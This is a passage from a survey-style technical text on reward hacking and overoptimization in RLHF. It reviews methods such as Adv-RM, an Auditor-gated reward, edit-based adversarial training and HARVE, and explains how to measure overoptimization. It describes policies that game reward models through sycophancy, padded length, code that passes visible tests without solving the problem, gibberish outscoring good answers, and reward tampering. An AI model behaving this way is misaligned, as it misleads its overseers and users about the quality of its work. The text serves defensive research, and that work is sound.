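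Language models were less reliable judges of these pairs. For the 70-billion-parameter target, Llama 405B counted only 24% of Adv-RM's attacks as successful. The weaknesses also differed between targets. Attacks on the 27-billion-parameter model transferred weakly, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not work on the other, so we can infer little about one reward model from repairing another.

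Retraining made the target harder to attack with each round. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded, and the team stopped there.

They then trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the retrained reward models and compared Adv-RM with an ordinary reward model, the mean of an ensemble, the mean minus the standard deviation, and RRM, which adds losing responses written for other prompts. Measured by the gold model, Adv-RM matched or beat the best alternative. It raised the peak gold score only slightly, and its main benefit was that the score hardly fell afterwards. When the reward models were trained on human preferences and language models judged the responses, the policy trained with Adv-RM improved on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. RRM came closest to Adv-RM, but its training was less stable. The designer can also combine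 Adv-RM with RRM.

An ordinary benchmark barely registered the difference. On RewardBench, the retrained model scored 84.0 and the ordinary one 83.3.

The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF, but it produces a single reward model, so scoring takes no more compute than before. Searching longer for more pairs may not help, because adding many more than 1,000 made the final policy worse. The team suspects the pairs were too similar to one another.

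Adv-RM also misses errors that its reward models share, as ensembles do. If both models overrate a response, the search does not favor it, so it never enters the training data.

### Gating the reward with an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the second reward model with a classifier, the Auditor. It takes as input the features from the reward model's last hidden layer and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. A language model called the Hacker is trained against both. Its objective is the average of

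R + 0.5 · log A

minus 0.1 times the KL divergence from its starting point. A response that the Auditor rates at 0.9 loses 0.05 points, and one that it rates at 0.1 loses 1.15. The Hacker is closer to a strategic subject than Adv-RM's search is, because it gains from a high score whether or not the response deserves it.

The Auditor's examples of genuine quality are preferred responses from the preference data, which the team checked against a measure of quality for each task. Its examples of exploitation come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good. To select the suspicious ones, the team computes

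(1 − C) · G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C is the cosine of the angle between two changes in features, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 5, so that G = 1. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's response resembles an even better answer and gets a value of 0.1. If C is 0.2, the high score comes from a different change in features, and the value is 0.8.

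The reward model stays fixed throughout. Once the Auditor is trained, the designer freezes it too and trains the actual policy on the gated reward

R · A^γ,

where γ sets how severe the gate is. On 500 good and 500 exploitative responses with similarly high scores, the reward model averaged 0.91 and 0.89, whereas the Auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a score of 0.9 would shrink to 0.71 at the first of these Auditor values and to 0.04 at the second.

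This multiplication works only for positive scores. A score of −1 with A = 0.21 would rise to −0.04, so a bad response would score higher for looking exploitative. Since the zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, a designer has to shift the scores above zero before multiplying.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three known faults: sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees; length, measured as the average number of tokens in a response; and code gaming, which is passing visible tests without solving the problem. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the retraining column, they refitted the reward model on the Hacker's responses without an Auditor.

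| Measure | Before RLHF | PPO | Ensemble mean | Adv-RM | Retraining on Hacker's responses | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length | 142 | 341 | 219 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Held-out tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

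Retraining alone achieved 79% of the Auditor's reduction in sycophancy, 85% of its reduction in length and 64% of its reduction in code gaming, so ordinary adversarial training provides most of the benefit. The gate's clearest contribution is selectivity, because it lowered helpfulness by less than 1 point, while retraining lowered it by nearly 9. The results were similar for the other two models that the team tested, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

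The comparison favours the Auditor somewhat, because its examples of good responses had passed a check on the fault being tested and the team chose the Auditor's size and γ separately for each task. The Auditor's accuracy at detecting exploits is also unclear. The paper reports error rates of 4% to 9% on high-scoring responses, but elsewhere it reports an average AUC of 0.82, which is the chance that a random genuine response gets a higher A than a random exploit. Error rates that low imply a higher AUC, so the two figures probably come from different sets of responses.

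Reading the features allows the Auditor to detect some errors that disagreement between reward models cannot reveal, since it doesn't need a second model that avoids the error. But it relies on the assumption that exploits depart from the direction of people's preferences. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss faults in the preference data and failures that follow this direction.

### Transfer between faults

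Learning one exploit made others more likely. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Protection transferred less evenly between faults. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer between either of these and code gaming gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The effects on policies followed the same pattern. Training the Auditor on sycophancy cut response length from 347 tokens to 178, and training it on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%.

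The Auditor trained on sycophancy also lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, but this is weak evidence of transfer because a KL penalty alone lowered Llama-2-7B's rate by about as much in the main experiment, from 60.8% to 47.9%. An Auditor trained on all three faults did nearly as well as the specialized ones, with 39.2% sycophancy, 165-token responses and 21.4% code gaming. The search therefore needs to include each kind of fault the designer wants to prevent.

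### Training on edited texts

A cheaper search starts from an existing response and edits it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, apply this to reward models and to the models that rank search results, because both give a text a single score. Their main insight concerns labels. Nobody has to judge the edited text if the edit can only make it worse, since it should then never outscore the original. For each response in the training data, they add a penalty of

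w · max{0, r(edited) − r(original)}²

to the usual loss. If the original scores 1 and the edited version 1.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the edited version scores lower, there is no penalty.

The combined method uses three kinds of edit: simple changes to characters and words, word swaps guided by the model's gradients, and the insertion of unrelated text. These edits test whether a text can gain points it doesn't deserve, which is what a strategic subject would try. The method also uses projected gradient descent, which simulates an attacker by slightly shifting each token's embedding in whatever way increases the training loss. The team left out a fifth method, training on paraphrases, because it did little for robustness.

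They trained combined reward models at medium and high strength and used these and an ordinary reward model to train Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B policies. At both penalty weights β, KL divergence per token was generally highest with the ordinary reward model, lower with the medium-strength model and lowest with the high-strength model. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' responses to about 1,800 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives wins and losses for the first policy named, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

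| Reward models compared | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium strength against ordinary | 46.3%, 42.6% | 46.1%, 39.9% |
| High strength against ordinary | 46.5%, 42.5% | 45.8%, 38.9% |
| Medium against high strength | 45.6%, 43.4% | 42.1%, 43.2% |

The advantage over the ordinary reward model is statistically significant in all four comparisons, but it is only 4 to 7 points. The difference between medium and high strength is not significant at either β. The high-strength model outperformed the ordinary one despite having a higher validation loss, so validation loss was a poor guide to how well a reward model would serve as an optimization target, as it was with ensembles.

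Tamber and colleagues interpret the lower divergence and better judgements as evidence of less reward hacking. That is plausible, because when a policy changes less and is preferred more, a smaller share of its changes has probably gone toward raising its reward without improving its responses. But the experiment has no gold score that rises and falls, so it does not show how much later a decline would begin.

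### Errors that the search did not cover

The same team tested their reward models on an attack that the combined training had left out, in which another language model proposes plausible word swaps. In the edit and swap attacks, the search changed a rejected response for up to 512 steps and succeeded if that response outscored the preferred one. Attacks that inserted sentences succeeded if the preferred response's score rose at all. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

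| Attack | In the training? | Ordinary | Combined, medium strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | Yes | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | Yes | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Inserted sentences | Yes | 2.33% | 0.03% |
| Plausible word swaps | No | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

Training against the first three attacks made the fourth slower but hardly less successful. Nearly two thirds of the edits and guided swaps, which the training did cover, also still worked given enough steps.

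Published reward models are similarly uneven at detecting faults in readable answers. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one of similar form, covering 13 kinds of flaw in five categories. Eight reward models, with between 0.6 billion and 20 billion parameters, preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of test pairs on average. But models, including larger ones, did much worse on some kinds of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly in every pair of one kind that tested legal reasoning, but in only 21% of pairs where the flawed response had dropped necessary caveats.

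HARVE, the repair that Liu and colleagues propose, edits only the weights of the last layer. For the three or four professional-domain flaws on which a reward model does worst, it takes the pairs that fooled the model and averages the difference in features between the flawed and the good response. These averages are the directions in which the model gives undeserved points. The new weights are

w − α · P · w,

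where P picks out the part of w that lies along those directions. If w is (2, 1) and the only such direction is the second feature, α = 1 gives (2, 0), which ignores that feature. The team chose α between 1.1 and 2.5 for each model. At α = 1.25 the weights would be (2, −0.25), which turns the feature into a slight disadvantage. This also follows the advice to put less weight on what is easy to fake, with the search identifying which features those are.

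HARVE raised the rate of correct choices on the flaws it targeted by 15 to 36 points, depending on the model. The average gain on the other flaws was 1 point, and three of the eight models got slightly worse. The next table averages the results over all eight models. The directions came only from the first three categories, whose pairs concern law, policy and compliance.

| Category | Supplied directions? | Original model | With HARVE |
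|---|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported authority | Yes | 75% | 84% |
| Broken reasoning | Yes | 79% | 89% |
| Sycophancy and missing caveats | Yes | 77% | 90% |
| Answering a different question | No | 67% | 73% |
| Polished style over substance | No | 80% | 79% |

Fine-tuning on the same pairs, mixed with five times as many general comparisons, gave smaller gains of 5, 2 and 6 points in the first three categories, and a gain of 1 point on style. Both repairs therefore helped mainly with the kinds of error in their examples. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the edited reward models, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit the remaining errors instead.

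Some of a reward model's errors occur on text that isn't readable language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that optimized nonsense text can still outscore good reference answers on a top-ranked reward model.

The reward model still needs outside labels when the search runs continuously. In co-evolution methods, the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other, and sometimes the same model both writes and judges the responses. Wang and colleagues, who use the term, warn that such a loop can stabilize an error that both sides share, and they recommend tying the loop to outside preferences or to real competition between the two. Success on errors that the search found shows only that the retraining worked on those errors, so a designer can also keep one kind of error out of the search and test the finished reward model on it, as the test with plausible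 word swaps did.

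## How to tell whether overoptimization has fallen

To judge a claimed reduction in overoptimization, a designer has to optimize a policy against the reward model and measure the policy's true reward, because a model that does better on a benchmark is not always a better target for optimization. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude that accuracy at judging responses may not match results in best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and they call for tests closer to the intended use. For example, reward models that score each step of a solution often help to select among finished answers, but training a policy against them can lead to severe reward hacking.

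### Drawing the curves

The designer first fixes the optimization budget (the largest n in best-of-n sampling, or the number of training steps) and uses it for both the conservative reward and a single reward model. Both methods should also get the same number of tuning attempts. The designer then measures the gold score, or another stand-in for the true reward, at many points and plots it against the KL divergence from the reference policy.

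For best-of-n, one batch of N responses per prompt gives the whole curve. The designer sorts the responses from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The expected gold score of best-of-n is then a weighted average, in which the response at position i has the weight

C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose four responses, in order of proxy score, have gold scores of 0, 1, 2 and 0.5. The expected gold score is 0.88 for n = 1, 1.08 for n = 2, 0.88 for n = 3 and 0.5 for n = 4, so even this small batch shows a rise and a fall. Large batches are expensive. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

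For reinforcement learning, the designer saves the policy at regular intervals and scores its responses to unseen prompts. The designer also has to estimate the divergence from samples. The plain average of the log-ratio is noisy and can be negative, so Coste and colleagues average half the square of the log-ratio instead. They write the formula for whole responses. Used that way, it gives an estimate of at least half the square of the true divergence, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. A true divergence of 10 would appear as 50 or more. Both curves need the same estimator, and divergences from different papers may not be comparable.

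The proxy and gold scores also need a common scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the initial policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, and rescaled each proxy so that its predicted preferences fitted the gold model's probabilities. Without this, doubling every proxy score would widen the gap between proxy and gold without changing any response.

### A worked example

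Suppose the two runs give the following results. The last row is the single reward model's run, stopped at its best point.

| Run | Peak true reward | Final true reward | Fall from peak | Final proxy score | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Conservative reward | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| Single reward model, stopped at its peak | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

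The conservative reward cut the fall by 92% and more than doubled the final true reward, so overoptimization decreased. But a designer who could stop the ordinary run at its peak would get a true reward of 1.0, which is higher than the conservative run ever reached.

Suppose both runs peak at the same point and then decline in a straight line. The ordinary reward model is then better than the conservative one only if the designer stops less than about 18% of the way from the peak to the end of the run.

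The divergence helps explain where an improvement came from. Suppose the conservative run ended at a divergence of 30 with a true reward of 0.85, and the ordinary run ended at 100. If the ordinary run's true reward was also 0.85 when it passed 30, the conservative reward only limited how far the policy moved, as a KL penalty or early stopping would have done. If the ordinary run's true reward had already fallen to 0.7 at that point, the conservative reward led to better responses at the same divergence.

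*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) treats the reward of the fully optimized policy as a good indicator of whether overoptimization exists. That policy is the limit reached by loosening the KL constraint indefinitely, and the final reward in an experiment approximates its reward. The final reward indicates how much harm continued optimization does, but not whether an earlier policy was better.

The gap between proxy and gold scores is harder to interpret because it can change when the gold score doesn't. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty widened the gap at a given KL divergence without changing the gold score. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the proxy score narrows the gap even if the gold score stays the same, so the designer should also report the gap before subtraction.

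Equal averages can also hide errors at the top of the scale, where optimization has the most effect. Suppose ten responses all have a gold score of 1, while the proxy gives nine of them 0.5 and the tenth 5.5. Both averages are 1, yet further optimization would favour the tenth response. Wolf and colleagues therefore standardize the scores and compare their whole distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy. Two reward models can rank responses differently even when their score distributions are identical, so the designer also needs to compare scores response by response.

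### When a designer can stop in time

The proxy score keeps rising after the true reward has peaked, so it cannot show when to stop. Ramé and colleagues note that this makes it harder to choose which saved policy to keep. Stopping in time requires another measure of quality, taken often enough to locate the peak.

A fall in overoptimization is easiest to detect where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. Elsewhere, the designer can pay people to compare responses from a few saved policies with those of the reference policy. With 400 comparisons per policy, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall of 10 points but not 3. Missing a small fall does little harm, so a rough measurement may be enough.

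A cheaper check is to score the policy with a second reward model that was not used to optimize it. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized the policy against one and evaluated it with the other. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap probably understated the overoptimization.

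A designer might also pay for human ratings on a small policy, find the divergence at which they peak, and stop a large policy at the same divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a small and a large policy peaked at nearly the same divergence. Two policy sizes are weak evidence for this rule, though, and it would apply only to the same optimizer and reward model.

These checks can't detect a fault they don't measure. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had done well on offline benchmarks and in users' comparisons, so neither result gave OpenAI a reason to stop earlier. A conservative reward is most useful in such cases, provided it covers the fault.

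The early-stopping baseline can also look better than it is. Suppose ten saved policies have the same true reward and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of the ten measurements will be 0.08 too high on average, which is nearly the whole difference between the peaks in the example. The designer should choose the stopping point on one set of prompts and report the result on another.

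### The designs of the main studies

The published experiments differ in how far they optimized and in who judged the result.

| Study | Policy parameters | Optimizer | Budget | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | Best-of-n and PPO | n up to 60,000; PPO mostly without a KL penalty | Gold model, 6 billion |
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Best-of-n and PPO | n up to 12,500; usually 3,000 PPO steps | Gold model, 7 billion |
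| Eisenstein and colleagues | 770 million for summaries; PaLM-2-XXS for dialogue | Best-of-n and PPO | n up to 32 or 64; PPO until roughly converged | T5-XXL reward model and PaLM-2-Large |
| Yu and colleagues | 3 billion | Best-of-n | n up to 512 | Whether the answer is correct |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 billion in the main runs | PPO | One or two passes through about 33,000 examples | DeepSeek-V3 |
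| Sun and colleagues (PURM) | 3 billion | PPO | At least 960 steps | GPT-4o-mini |
| Bukharin and colleagues (Adv-RM) | 8 billion | Reinforcement learning | Continued past the peak | Gold model, 70 billion, and language-model judges |
| *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* | 7 to 8 billion | PPO | One pass through the prompts | GPT-4, with people and Claude for some comparisons |

### What weakens the evidence

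Only Yu and colleagues' main evaluator checks answers directly. The other evaluators rely mostly on learned models, which make errors. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), for instance, the gold model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on human preferences about summaries and dialogue. Its validation accuracy is 75.2%, so it disagrees with about a quarter of the recorded human choices. A policy's gold-model score could therefore rise even as people judge its outputs to be worse.

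Gao and colleagues warn that results with gold models may not transfer to real training because reward models tend to be correlated. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate a response, the experiment counts that response as a success. The setup also leaves out cases where the labels do not reflect what people want. Shared errors probably explain why Eisenstein and colleagues measured less reward hacking with a T5-XXL evaluator than with PaLM-2.

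A preference for longer answers is a likely shared error. According to Ramé and colleagues, human labelers often rely on simple criteria such as length, bullet points and politeness. A judge with the same habit will score a policy higher for writing longer answers, which is one of the most common results of overoptimization. Studies should therefore report the average length of responses and either compare responses of similar length or correct the win rates for length, as Fu and colleagues did.

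A method can appear free of overoptimization if its test uses too small a search budget to reach the point where the gold score starts to fall. Suppose the gold score follows Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n and peaks at a divergence of 4.8. By the usual formula, best-of-64 has a divergence of about 3.2, so the score would still be rising. Best-of-12,500 has a divergence of about 8.4, where the score would be about 10% below its peak.

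Studies also draw their KL curves differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score and KL divergence during a single run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through training may not be the best one possible at that divergence, so they trained a separate policy to rough convergence for each penalty weight. The two kinds of curve measure different things, so researchers shouldn't compare one method's training path with another's finished policies.

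A comparison of methods also depends on the penalty weight each one uses. In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues used the KL weight that produced the best final gold score for each method. With noisy labels, that weight was 0.1 for the ensemble mean and 0.01 for the other methods. Tuning each method separately is fair, but it requires gold scores that a designer would not have in practice.

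Most of these experiments take too much compute to repeat many times. Coste and colleagues averaged their main PPO results over three seeds and used one seed for the other PPO results, where they saw little variation. For single reward models, they averaged over the five members of the ensemble. Differences among those five show how much single models vary, but measuring how much ensembles vary would require training several ensembles separately.

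An improved gold score also doesn't rule out that the agent altered the scoring system itself. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) classifies this separately as reward tampering.

### Ensembles, weight averaging and penalties side by side

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments that test several of the counterparts under the same conditions, alongside the paper's own method, EPPO. A layer's energy loss is the sum of the absolute values entering it minus the sum of those leaving it. Energy loss in the policy's final layer rose during PPO, and it rose most for responses that showed signs of reward hacking. EPPO subtracts from the reward a multiple of the change in this energy loss since the start of training.

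The team compared EPPO with five-member ensembles, a six-model version of WARM, and PPO with a penalty on either KL divergence or length. All the policies compared below were versions of Llama3-8B. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives EPPO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points, so a lower number is better for the opponent.

| Opponent | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR | Average |
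|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, single reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 | 62 |
| Ensemble, mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 46 |
| Length penalty | 60 | 34 | 42 | 24 | 40 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 | 36 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 | 36 |
| KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 | 36 |
| WARM | 45 | 42 | 34 | 20 | 35 |

EPPO came first, with WARM, the two conservative ensembles and the KL penalty nearly tied for second. The ensemble mean was about 10 points behind them, and ordinary PPO was last. The ranking among the other methods is indirect, because each was compared only with EPPO, and it changes with the task. Among them, worst-case optimization did best on helpful dialogue and AlpacaFarm, the KL penalty on harmless dialogue, and the variance penalty on TL;DR.

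The KL penalty result is the most useful one for a designer, because a tuned KL penalty needs only one reward model and did as well on average as scoring every response with five reward models. The tuning was important, though. Miao and colleagues tried five weights between 0.0001 and 0.5, and the best was 0.01 on AlpacaFarm but 0.1 on TL;DR, where using 0.01 would have increased EPPO's margin from 39 points to 45. The ensembles also appear to have run without the small KL penalty that Coste and colleagues found they needed under PPO, which would put them at a disadvantage.

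EPPO's lead should be treated with similar caution, because the team tuned EPPO's penalty weight by hand for the best results. Two human experts preferred its responses to those from the KL and length penalties, with win rates close to those from GPT-4's judgments, but they did not judge the ensembles or WARM.

These comparisons also measure which finished policy GPT-4 preferred, not how far each policy fell from its peak. The team tracked win rates during training only for EPPO, ordinary PPO and the two penalties. Ordinary PPO got much worse late in training, and the length penalty got somewhat worse. The KL penalty prevented the decline but limited the gain. For the ensembles and WARM, the team instead looked for outliers among InfoRM's internal features for the responses, treating such outliers as a sign of reward hacking. These methods produced fewer outliers than a single reward model,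 but did not eliminate them.

Sun and colleagues' results also favour the worst case over the mean, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results favour the mean, so the evidence does not support a general ranking of the ensemble rules.

### The price of conservatism

The good responses that a conservative reward rejects are the counterpart of Milli and colleagues' social burden. A designer can measure this cost by comparing choices on the same candidates. Let q be the true reward of the response that the plain score picks, and q′ that of the response that the conservative score picks. Then

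benefit = average of max{0, q′ − q}

price = average of max{0, q − q′},

and the benefit minus the price is the overall change in true reward.

Suppose the conservative score changes the choice on 40 of 100 prompts. On 30 of them the new response is better by 1 point, and on the other 10 it is worse by 0.6. Averaged over all 100 prompts, the benefit is 0.30 points, the loss is 0.06 and the net gain is 0.24. Reporting only the net gain would hide that a quarter of the changes made the response worse. The designer can inspect those ten prompts for a pattern, such as correct answers that use an uncommon method. In reinforcement learning, the two policies write different responses, so the designer has to compare their average true rewards on each prompt.

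The published experiments seldom measure the performance a method loses separately from the overoptimization it prevents. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case optimization can reduce performance because it is so conservative, but their main measure is the overall gold score. Shihab and colleagues come closer in a study of games and control tasks, not language models. Their detectors of reward hacking had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, so about 22% of the episodes they flagged were legitimate, and they missed about 18% of the real cases. Their countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% with a performance overhead of 9.1%. The team expects the trade-off to be harder in practice, partly because of false alarms.

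### Costs in production

The experiments in the table of designs are research runs, so they do not show which of these methods developers use in released models. Cost would influence that choice, and Liu and colleagues list the costs of collecting labels, training the reward model, scoring responses and maintaining the system after deployment. Reward models that write a critique before scoring give richer feedback but take longer. For systems that handle many requests, Liu and colleagues suggest a lightweight check or a cascade, in which checks that need little computation run before those that need more.

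A cascade can reproduce worst-case best-of-n exactly. The designer scores every candidate with one member of the ensemble, then runs the other members on one candidate at a time, starting with the highest score. The search can stop when the next candidate's first score is no higher than the best minimum found so far, because a candidate's minimum cannot exceed its first score. Suppose the first member's scores are 4.0, 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5, and the minimum over all members is 1.0 for the first candidate and 1.9 for the second. The search can stop after the second candidate because 1.8 is below 1.9, so the other members don't have to score the remaining two. The cascade saves less computation when the first member overrates many candidates, since the other members then have to score each of them.
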